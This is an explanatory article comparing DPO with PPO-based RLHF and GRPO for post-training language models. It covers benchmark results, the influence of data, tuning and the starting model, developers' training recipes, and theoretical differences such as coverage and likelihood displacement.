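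CodeContests is a harder set of problems. Each 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem. The researchers ran these on the public tests in the problem description and submitted ten to the hidden tests. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, beating the previous record of 16.4%, set by the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. Iterative DPO cut the supervised model's score to 3.2%. Offline DPO, which trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, scored zero. After one pass through the data, its model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

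### Three settings that PPO needed

PPO needed more than ordinary settings to achieve these results. Xu and colleagues started from a basic version with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one at a time. The CodeContests column in this table gives the share of problems that at least one of 1,000 programs solved.

| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
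|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO more than halved the model's score on introductory APPS problems. A team that tested only this version would have concluded that PPO makes models worse at code, and would have found it worse than iterative DPO.

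Advantage normalisation undid most of the damage. It rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This keeps the size of the updates steady even when nearly every program gets no reward and a few get the full reward.

Larger batches help for a related reason. If 2% of a model's programs are correct, a batch of 64 contains about one correct program on average, and more than a quarter of such batches contain none. A batch of 512 contains about ten. In a conference presentation of the work, Xu and colleagues recommended batches of at least 512 answers.

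The third change moves the reference model's weights a small step towards the policy's after each update, making them an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. The KL penalty still discourages sudden changes, but the policy can eventually move much further from where it started. This helped most on the harder problems. Because the reference model moves, PPO was no longer maximising quite the same objective as the one behind the DPO loss, which measures distance from a fixed model.

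On dialogue, by contrast, the three changes together raised PPO's reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and basic PPO already scored well above DPO's 0.611. Careful tuning therefore mattered mostly on the code tasks.

Xu and colleagues also tuned DPO, though less thoroughly than PPO. They tried several batch sizes and three values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, but only one learning rate. Dialogue rewards ranged from 0.597 to 0.611 across the $\beta$ values, so the choice of $\beta$ within that range does not explain why DPO did worse than PPO. They trained PPO for five passes on dialogue and 16 on code, and kept the version that did best on validation data. They trained DPO for two passes on dialogue and one on code, where it was already making the model worse.

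### Five datasets and eleven benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities and gave both methods the same labelled data. They trained the supervised version of Tülu 2 13B with each method, separately on each of five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs per dataset. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and also drew PPO's prompts from those pairs.

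The eleven benchmarks covered six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six category scores. The last four columns of the table show PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

| Preference data | DPO overall | PPO overall | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
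| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Average difference | | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO had the higher overall score on every dataset, but its average lead was only 0.7 points, much less than the differences between datasets. A paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.05 (about 0.04 when calculated from the five overall scores in the table), so the lead was fairly consistent across datasets. The test doesn't account for how much scores vary between repeats of the same training run, which could matter here. An appendix to the paper gives a score of 61.7 for the same PPO set-up that scored 62.2 in the main comparison, a difference almost as large as PPO's average lead.

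PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which consists of volunteers' votes on chatbots' answers. Training on those votes lowered the supervised model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, DPO's models were on average slightly safer than PPO's.

PPO's advantage in coding is more convincing because it appeared with all five datasets. DPO lowered the supervised model's coding score with three of them, while PPO raised it with all five. Most of PPO's lead in reasoning came from the Nectar dataset. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their working on mathematical and reasoning problems, which may have helped. DPO scored higher on truthfulness with every dataset except UltraFeedback, which gave both methods their best overall results.

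The researchers tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$ for DPO, and several KL penalties for PPO, in pilot runs on two of the datasets. Neither method therefore had an obvious tuning advantage, which makes this test fairer than most, though its result is less dramatic.

### Larger reward models and a failed run

PPO can also learn from a reward model much larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on UltraFeedback, the policy's overall score rose from 62.2 to 62.8, 1.8 points ahead of DPO. Almost all the improvement came from GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. None of the DPO runs used a model of that size, so this larger lead does not come from the algorithm alone.

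When each reward model chose the best of 16 answers from the supervised model, the small one raised the average score by 5.8 points and the large one by 10.3. PPO turned little of that extra ability into better answers, except in mathematics. When the team used GSM8K's training questions as prompts, without giving the model their answers, PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model reached 62%, against 46% for the supervised model. Offline DPO cannot use such questions because they are unlabelled.

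The team then repeated the main steps with Llama 3 8B. The supervised model scored 61.3 overall and DPO raised this to 64.1. PPO reached 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. (The paper's text describes DPO as doing better than PPO on Llama 3, but its own table shows the reverse, so this is probably a slip.)

Another run used the large reward model and a prompt mixture with more mathematics and code. Its score fell to 58.9, below that of the supervised model, which had no preference training. The reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6, although the new prompts should have helped with reasoning if anything. The same change had lowered the Llama 2 version's score by only 0.4 points. From the same starting point, PPO also produced the best model in the study.

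### Do the coding results count as evidence about RLHF?

PPO's most impressive scores came on APPS and CodeContests, where the reward came from running tests instead of from human preferences. PPO therefore had no reward model whose mistakes it could exploit. Developers now usually call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name introduced in *Tulu 3*. RLHF uses a learned, imperfect score, and the results on these two benchmarks do not measure how well PPO performs with one.

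The same tests that gave PPO its exact rewards were also used to label iterative DPO's pairs, so exact rewards do not explain why iterative DPO did worse. But PPO could learn more from those tests, because it generated and tested new programs throughout 16 passes over the problems. Iterative DPO used five programs per problem, and for many problems its chosen answer was a solution that the model had not written.

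DPO's score of zero on CodeContests is probably also due largely to the set-up. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO was very sensitive to its starting point. When they trained Code Llama 13B on APPS without first fine-tuning it on programs like those in the preference data, DPO solved 0.24% of the problems and PPO solved 13.8%. With the fine-tuning step, DPO solved 12.8% and PPO solved 15.1%. PPO's robustness to a poor starting point is an advantage, but a developer using DPO could avoid most of the problem by fine-tuning first.

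Later in 2024, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO can improve a coding model. They had each model write eight programs for each of many problems, ran the tests, and picked one correct and one incorrect program per problem. About 3,000 such pairs were enough to raise the scores of all three models they tried. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, CodeQwen1.5 7B rose from 82.9% to 87.8% and Code Llama 7B from 39.0% to 42.7%. The latter gain is only about six problems.

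The team also swapped two models' training pairs, so that each learned from the other's programs. CodeQwen1.5 still improved, but by less. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored lower than before on three of the four tests, by less than two points. Training on another model's programs therefore made DPO less effective but did not come close to destroying either model's ability to write code, so it is unlikely to explain the CodeContests result by itself.

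These problems were much easier than those in CodeContests, and Miao and colleagues did not train a PPO model for comparison. On harder tasks, offline training may still lack good examples. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) reports that DPO made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's programs correct more often but did little to make them faster on difficult problems, because the original model had rarely written solutions that were both correct and fast. Training on a fixed set of programs can still help a model with hard problems. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gains at all three difficulty levels of APPS+, a successor to APPS, from offline training with a version of RLOO instead of DPO.

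### What PPO's lead costs

Ivison and colleagues gave PPO and DPO the same labelled data but not the same amount of computation. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, and the reward model took about ten hours to train. DPO took nine hours. Generating new answers took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

The team cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers to 512 prompts at once, instead of 64, while keeping the same number of updates. But the overall score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, practically the same as DPO's 61.0. So on this dataset, PPO's small lead depended on generating every answer with the newest version of the model, which is the slowest way to run it.

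DPO seems unlikely to catch up with PPO just by training for longer. Ivison and colleagues already gave DPO three passes over the data and PPO only one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports a more direct test, with online DPO in place of PPO. Online DPO beat offline DPO when both started from the same model and took the same number of training steps. It also did better when offline DPO made a second pass over its data and online DPO used those steps to train on newly written answers. The comparison equalised training steps but not total computation, because writing the new answers also takes computation.

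### Later comparisons

The clearest support since 2024 comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, who compared offline DPO with GRPO instead of PPO. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained offline DPO on pairs of answers generated by that same model, so unfamiliar answers cannot explain why GRPO did better.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | NuminaMath accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
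|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 59.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 62.8 |

GRPO beat offline DPO by 22 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by about 20 on Arena-Hard, a chat test with harder prompts. GPT-4 judged both tests, and GRPO was also well ahead when GPT-4o was the judge. In Ivison and colleagues' study, PPO's average lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was only 3.4 points. GRPO's gains in mathematics were smaller than its gains in chat, at 4.4 and 2.4 points, and used exact rewards, like Xu and colleagues' coding results. GRPO's chat results used a learned reward model, so they are closer to ordinary RLHF.

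However, online DPO did at least as well as GRPO on all four tests. The study is strong evidence against training once on a fixed set of answers, but it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning is better than the DPO loss.

Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better than DPO on HH-RLHF, but more recent studies have not reproduced that result. In the test by He and colleagues, offline DPO had a slightly higher win rate than PPO. However, in both the Xu and He studies, a reward model not used in training gave PPO's answers a higher average score, though the margin in the He study was uncertain.

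*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports poor results for PPO on this dataset. A new method that used the same preference model as PPO won 57% of comparisons against PPO and performed about as well as DPO. The paper's explanation is that the Bradley-Terry model may fit these conversations badly. DPO also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so a bad fit would not by itself explain why PPO did worse.

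A few months after *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, some of the same researchers got a different result while developing Tülu 3. They trained a reward model on one of their DPO datasets and ran PPO on the same prompts, with several KL penalties. PPO's average score stayed slightly below DPO's. PPO also took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought that more work could well have improved PPO's score. They chose DPO for the preference stage because it needed less compute, and kept PPO for tasks with verifiable rewards.

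An earlier test in the same project, using UltraFeedback, was just as close. The supervised model scored 55.7 on average, DPO 55.2, and PPO 54.5 or 55.5 depending on its KL penalty, so neither method improved on the starting model. The best result, 57.3, came from a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, though this version scored as low as 46.8 with other settings.

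## The view that data, tuning and starting model matter more than the algorithm

In the Tülu 3 trials, DPO and PPO performed so similarly that the developers chose between them mainly on cost. Some researchers consider such results typical and argue that the preference pairs, training settings and starting model affect output quality more than the choice between DPO and RLHF does.

In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that DPO can be a reasonable choice because "data is often far more important than algorithms". Lambert still places DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. In the same chapter, Lambert also ranks the initial model and the data far above the algorithm, but that remark is about the many variants of DPO, not the choice between DPO and RLHF.

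Ivison and colleagues reached a similar ranking by experiment, with the quality of the preference data first, the algorithm second, the reward model third and the choice of extra prompts last. Lambert was on that team, so the two rankings are not independent.

### Fourteen datasets under DPO

Before comparing DPO with PPO, the team trained the supervised version of Tülu 2 13B with DPO on each of 14 public preference datasets. They then tested each resulting model on the same 11 benchmarks.

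| Preference data | Source of the preferences | Examples | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | | | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
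| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | AI | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 57.2 |
| Orca pairs | AI | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 57.2 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
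| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, separate scores | AI | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

Scores differed by 9.5 points between the best and worst datasets, while PPO's average lead over DPO in the same study was 0.7 points. Three datasets made the model worse than it was before any preference training, and three more improved it by only 0.1 points.

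The last two rows use the same collection of AI-scored answers. In one version, the team used a single overall score to label answers as chosen or rejected. In the other, they used the average of separate scores for different qualities of each answer. Averaging raised the result by 0.7 points, the same as PPO's average lead. Both differences are small enough that chance variation between training runs could explain part of them.

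DPO and PPO also ranked the five datasets that the team used with both methods in the same order, from Chatbot Arena as the worst to UltraFeedback as the best. DPO trained on UltraFeedback scored 61.0, while PPO trained on any of the other four scored at most 58.7.

In the early days of DPO, *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, raised the question of whether UltraFeedback happened to suit DPO, since Zephyr and Tülu 2 had both relied on it. The dataset seems to have suited PPO at least as well, because PPO's 1.2-point lead on it was at least as large as on any of the other four datasets.

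Still, comparing 9.5 with 0.7 exaggerates the importance of data, because 9.5 is the gap between the best and worst datasets, while 0.7 is an average. Eight of the 14 datasets scored between 56.9 and 58.1, a spread of 1.2 points, which is no more than PPO's largest lead. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which scored low mainly because they damaged the model's safety, the full range falls from 9.5 to 4.8 points. A developer who swaps one ordinary dataset for another may gain no more than one who swaps DPO for PPO, but moving from an ordinary dataset to UltraFeedback added three or four points.

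The benefit of good data also depended on what was tested. Scores for factual knowledge stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 across the datasets, while scores for truthfulness ranged from 54.7 to 69.3. Preference data seems to have changed the way the models answered much more than their factual knowledge.

### What makes preference data useful

More data helped surprisingly little. HelpSteer, with 9,270 examples, did as well as HH-RLHF, which has 17 times as many. Cutting StackExchange from 500,000 examples to 60,908 for the comparison with PPO lowered DPO's overall score by 1.1 points. Cutting Nectar to the same size lowered it by 0.8 points, and cutting HH-RLHF lowered it by only 0.3.

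Ivison and colleagues noticed that HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both contain ratings for separate aspects of each answer instead of a single overall judgement. Their tests on different parts of UltraFeedback suggested that rating aspects separately mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the answers.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an experiment that separately varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers in each preference pair. In one set of runs, the chosen answer was always the best available, and the rejected answer ranged from fairly good to poor. In the other, the rejected answer was always from the lowest tier, and the chosen answer ranged from moderate to high quality. The quality of the chosen answer had a much greater effect. Varying the rejected answer's quality produced no steady trend.

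This is a little surprising, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios and doesn't give the chosen answer more weight.

A rival idea, the delta learning hypothesis, is that the gap in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than which models wrote them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed it in 2025, arguing that even weak answers can be useful training data when paired with weaker ones. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently applied it in the same way. They took their chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. This method needs no judge because the developers assume that the larger model's answer is better.

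The two findings are hard to reconcile in their simplest forms. Making the rejected answer worse did not help steadily, as it should have if only the gap between the chosen and rejected answers mattered. The Qwen pairs cannot separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen answer's quality, because they combine a good chosen answer with a large gap.

Wrong labels are a more obvious problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that if the label on a pair is more likely than not to favour the worse answer, DPO pushes the model towards worse answers. It describes a filter that scores both answers with a reward model and discards any pair in which the rejected answer scores at least as high as the chosen one. This filter requires a separate reward model, which DPO otherwise does without, but only to prepare the data.

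Bad labels are a problem for RLHF too, because a reward model trained on mislabelled pairs would learn the same mistakes. These studies of pairs show that DPO's results depend heavily on the data, but they don't measure whether RLHF's results depend on it as much.

### Tuning

DPO's history shows how much the settings can matter. The method appeared in May 2023, but according to Lambert, people didn't find data and settings that worked until about the autumn. DPO turned out to need a surprisingly low learning rate, so a comparison run that summer could easily have made it look useless.

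PPO is at least as sensitive to its set-up as DPO. In the programming experiments by Xu and colleagues, the three changes to PPO's set-up determined which method scored higher. On introductory problems, these changes raised the largest model's score by more than twice tuned PPO's final lead over iterative DPO.

That example supports the argument about tuning, but it is also a reason to care about the algorithm, because a large gap between PPO and DPO remained once Xu and colleagues had tuned PPO properly. Someone with the time and skill to tune either method would still want to know which gives better outputs at its best.

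### The starting model

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the newer, smaller Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher after supervised fine-tuning alone than Llama 2 13B did after DPO training on the best of the 14 datasets. With DPO, Llama 3 8B also beat the best score that PPO achieved with Llama 2.

The starting model affects a developer's choice between DPO and RLHF only if it changes which method gives better outputs, because the developer can apply either method to the better model.

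Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, report a case in which it did. They took prompts from HH-RLHF and had GPT-5.1 write 4,000 example answers, half for adults and half for children. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions, from two starting points, the Instruct model itself and a version first fine-tuned on GPT-5.1's answers. They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 4B.

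Each DPO pair combined a chosen answer from GPT-5.1 with a rejected answer from Qwen. The reinforcement learning baseline, which the paper calls "direct reward", used GRPO. The larger Gemma 3 27B rated each new answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and again for harmlessness, and the average was the reward. This differs from two-stage RLHF because nobody trained the scorer on the preference pairs. The two methods therefore learned from different information as well as in different ways.

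Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Instruct model on 400 prompts, once for each audience. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Model and starting point | Before this training | After DPO | After direct-reward GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Instruct | 50% by definition | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, after fine-tuning | 79.0% | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma, Instruct | 50% by definition | 47.1% | 68.4% |
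| Gemma, after fine-tuning | 50.1% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

With Qwen, GRPO beat DPO by 25 points when training started from the Instruct model, but DPO beat GRPO by 8 points when training started after fine-tuning. With Gemma, GRPO led by about 21 points in both cases.

DPO accounts for only part of the reversal. Fine-tuning alone had already brought Qwen to 79.0%, and DPO's further gain of three points is within the margin of error. GRPO made the fine-tuned model worse, probably because the scorer rated answers by different standards from those the model had learned from GPT-5.1.

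DPO may have done poorly from the Instruct model because neither that model nor its reference copy was likely to write answers like GPT-5.1's. Xu and colleagues had also found that DPO did poorly when its training answers were unlike those of the starting model. DPO may also have barely changed the model. In 344 of the 800 comparisons, the judge switched its verdict when the order of the two answers changed, which suggests that it often found little difference between them. The DPO run used a fairly strong $\beta$ of 0.5 and lasted 250 updates, compared with 1,250 for GRPO.

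Gemma's results are harder to interpret because the rejected answers in its DPO pairs came from Qwen, so DPO was penalising another model's faults. Each result also comes from a single training run. Wiliński and colleagues warn that the win rates are "not head-to-head rankings", because they compared every model only with the original Instruct model. A model with a higher win rate could still lose to another trained model in a direct comparison.

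The same study shows more clearly that the algorithm can be secondary. Its main subject is PARED, a different reward for GRPO that comes from a simple classifier trained to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from the model's own. Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen model, GRPO reached a win rate of 85.8% with PARED, 73.8% with the direct scores, and only 58.1% with PARED when the researchers stopped updating the classifier during training. The win rate varied by 28 points even though the algorithm and the number of updates were the same each time. With the fine-tuned Gemma model, the direct scores did better than PARED, with win rates of 75.9% and 61.8%. Researchers who had tried only one of these rewards could have reported that reinforcement learning was better than DPO or much worse.

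### What developers use

If one method gave clearly better outputs, well-funded developers might settle on it. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarises how developers have trained their models after pre-training on large amounts of text. Several recipes use rejection sampling, in which a model writes many answers to each prompt and only the best go into the next round of fine-tuning.

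| Model | Date | Main stages after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | SFT, then rounds of rejection sampling and PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT on selected answers, more reinforcement learning |
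| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | SFT, separate specialist models, then merging them into one |

The use of RLHF for InstructGPT and Llama 2 is not evidence about the quality of DPO. OpenAI built InstructGPT more than a year before DPO existed, and Meta released Llama 2 two months after the DPO paper, when few people knew how to make the method work.

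Llama 3 is more informative, since Meta had experience with PPO and used DPO instead. But Meta still trained a reward model, which selected the best of several new answers to each prompt, and used the best models from each round in the next. Because the recipe kept both a reward model and fresh answers, it is weak evidence about the simple offline version of DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset.

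Tülu 3's developers measured both methods and found them nearly tied, so they could choose based on cost. They also had organisational reasons to keep the recipe simple. In the June 2026 Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert recalls that the Allen Institute for AI wanted to beat Llama 3's results but could not expand its organisation as Meta had. A recipe with three clear stages suited a smaller group. The institute used much the same recipe for Olmo 3 a year later because, Lambert says, the organisation had not changed much.

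### Why leading developers moved away from DPO

Another change began with DeepSeek R1, whose developers made reinforcement learning the main part of post-training and used no DPO. Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says that most leading recipes then dropped DPO and put preferences into the reward for a reinforcement learning stage.

Neither Lambert nor Timbers presents this as the result of a test. Lambert hypothesises that DPO is most useful for cleaning up a model trained on several other models' answers, as Olmo 3 was on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek. A laboratory that generates better-matched training data from its own models has less to clean up. Timbers suspects that some of the changes were "driven by what's in fashion" rather than by careful experiments.

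Conventional RLHF has also gone out of fashion. Most of the reinforcement learning in newer recipes rewards correct solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and similar fields, and Lambert says that reward models are no longer its main target. DPO's decline since 2025 therefore does not show that RLHF is a better way to learn from preferences. Timbers mentions one exception, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers kept a traditional RLHF stage and saw large gains from it. Those gains suggest that preference training is still worth doing, but not that DPO would have worked less well.

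By 2026, many developers had moved to a recipe in which neither DPO nor RLHF is central. They train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and safety, mostly with SFT and reinforcement learning. A single general model then writes its own answers and is trained to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives to each token. Xiaomi introduced this approach, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, with MiMo-V2-Flash. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists. Lambert and Timbers say the approach is popular partly because training one model on everything at once eventually makes it better at some tasks and worse at others. They also point out that separate teams can build the specialists in parallel, an organisational advantage that has nothing to do with the quality of any one algorithm.

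Developers still use DPO. SmolLM 3, Olmo 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 all used it in 2025. LFM2 applied a length-normalised version to a set of answers that included newly generated ones, before a final stage of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA combined DPO with a related method in some of its Nemotron 3 models. In a lecture, Lambert describes DPO as a path to a solid model "but not to the best model", because most large laboratories have the engineers to build something with higher peak performance. Lambert is an experienced developer, but offers this as a hypothesis about DPO's role and gives no measurements to support it.

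Large and small developers could also agree about which method gives better answers and still choose differently, because their costs differ. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. For Beam, a model that Reflection AI released in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pre-training did. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. A company that already runs reinforcement learning on this scale saves almost nothing by using DPO for preferences, and would have to maintain an extra training stage. A small team without such a system would have to build one to use RLHF.

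Little is known about what the largest developers found in their own tests. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models since Tülu 3 have not released full details of their training. Closed laboratories may have compared DPO and RLHF on much larger models than the published studies did, but outsiders can usually learn at most which method a company kept, not what it was compared with or how much better it performed.

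## Whether the two methods aim at the same result

Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO and PPO on the same preference comparisons and found a small, fairly consistent gap between the results. Tuning and chance could explain a gap this small. But the proof that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy depends on several conditions, few of which real training fully meets.

For both methods to reach the same policy, people's preferences have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there have to be enough comparisons to determine the relative score of every possible answer. The reference model has to give each answer a nonzero probability. The reward model has to be able to represent people's true scores, and the policy has to be able to represent the ideal policy. Training has to find the minimum of each loss.

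A failure of the Bradley-Terry model does not by itself favour either method. If both networks could represent any function, fitting the same formula to the same preference judgements would give the same imperfect result. Failures of the other conditions can make the results of DPO and RLHF differ.

### Answers that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing comparisons with an example that has three possible answers. The dataset contains only one comparison, in which answer 1 beat answer 2.

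| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| RLHF policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the policy gives answers 1 and 2 with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is positive, so a policy that gives answer 1 with probability 0.1 and answer 3 with probability 0.9 minimises the loss. RLHF cannot produce this policy because the reference model never gives answer 3, which makes the KL penalty for giving it infinite.

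From this, Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

The example is extreme. As Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*, it assumes that people always prefer answer 1 to answer 2, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite gap between their scores. This does not matter much, because even if people preferred answer 1 only 73% of the time, the loss would fix the ratio between the probabilities of answers 1 and 2 but leave the probability of answer 3 undetermined.

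The reference model's zero probability matters more. A real language model gives every token, and therefore every answer, a probability above zero. The KL penalty is then finite, and the theorem's distinction disappears for networks that can represent anything. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the ideal RLHF policy for some reward model that fits the comparisons equally well, because the comparisons don't limit the reward model's score for answer 3 either.

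If the reference model gave answer 3 a 1% chance and $\beta$ were 0.1, RLHF would arrive at the same 10% and 90% split if the reward model scored answer 3 only about 0.6 points above answer 1. The penalty protects much better against answers that the reference model would hardly ever write. If answer 3 were 100 tokens long, with an average probability of 14% per token, the required lead would be about 20 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead that large means people would prefer answer 3 by odds of hundreds of millions to one, and a reward model is unlikely to make so large a mistake.

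Song and colleagues generalise this difference. If reward scores stay within a fixed range, RLHF can raise any answer's probability only up to a limit. DPO has no such limit for answers outside its dataset. To guarantee a good result from DPO, they need a condition they call global coverage, meaning that no policy the network can represent gives any answer more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference model. For RLHF, it is enough that this condition holds for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

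These are worst cases. In a real network the same weights produce every answer, so training on some answers changes the probabilities of others, and these changes may be harmless or even useful. Xu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, using small neural networks and a dataset that left out many pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some missing answers too highly, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low. The experiment shows that the problem can occur when every answer starts with some probability, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a large model.

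### When both answers become less likely

In a related problem that does occur in large models, the chosen answers become less likely even as the DPO loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The loss allows it because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one give the same loss as −2 and −7. In the second case, both answers have become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair.

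In each training run, Razin and colleagues used a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to a low of 3%, on average over ten prompts. This was mostly harmless, because the tokens that gained probability were variants such as lowercase "yes". But when they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

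This happens because a language model represents each token as a vector and favours tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction to its current internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Anything the two vectors share, presumably including the negative meaning, cancels out. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align with the remaining difference, and these may have the opposite meaning.

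For longer answers, the team derived a similarity score from the model's internal states while it processes the two answers. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers' probability fell further in groups where the paired answers were more similar, and rose in the groups where they were least similar. The number of characters that differed between two answers did not predict the effect.

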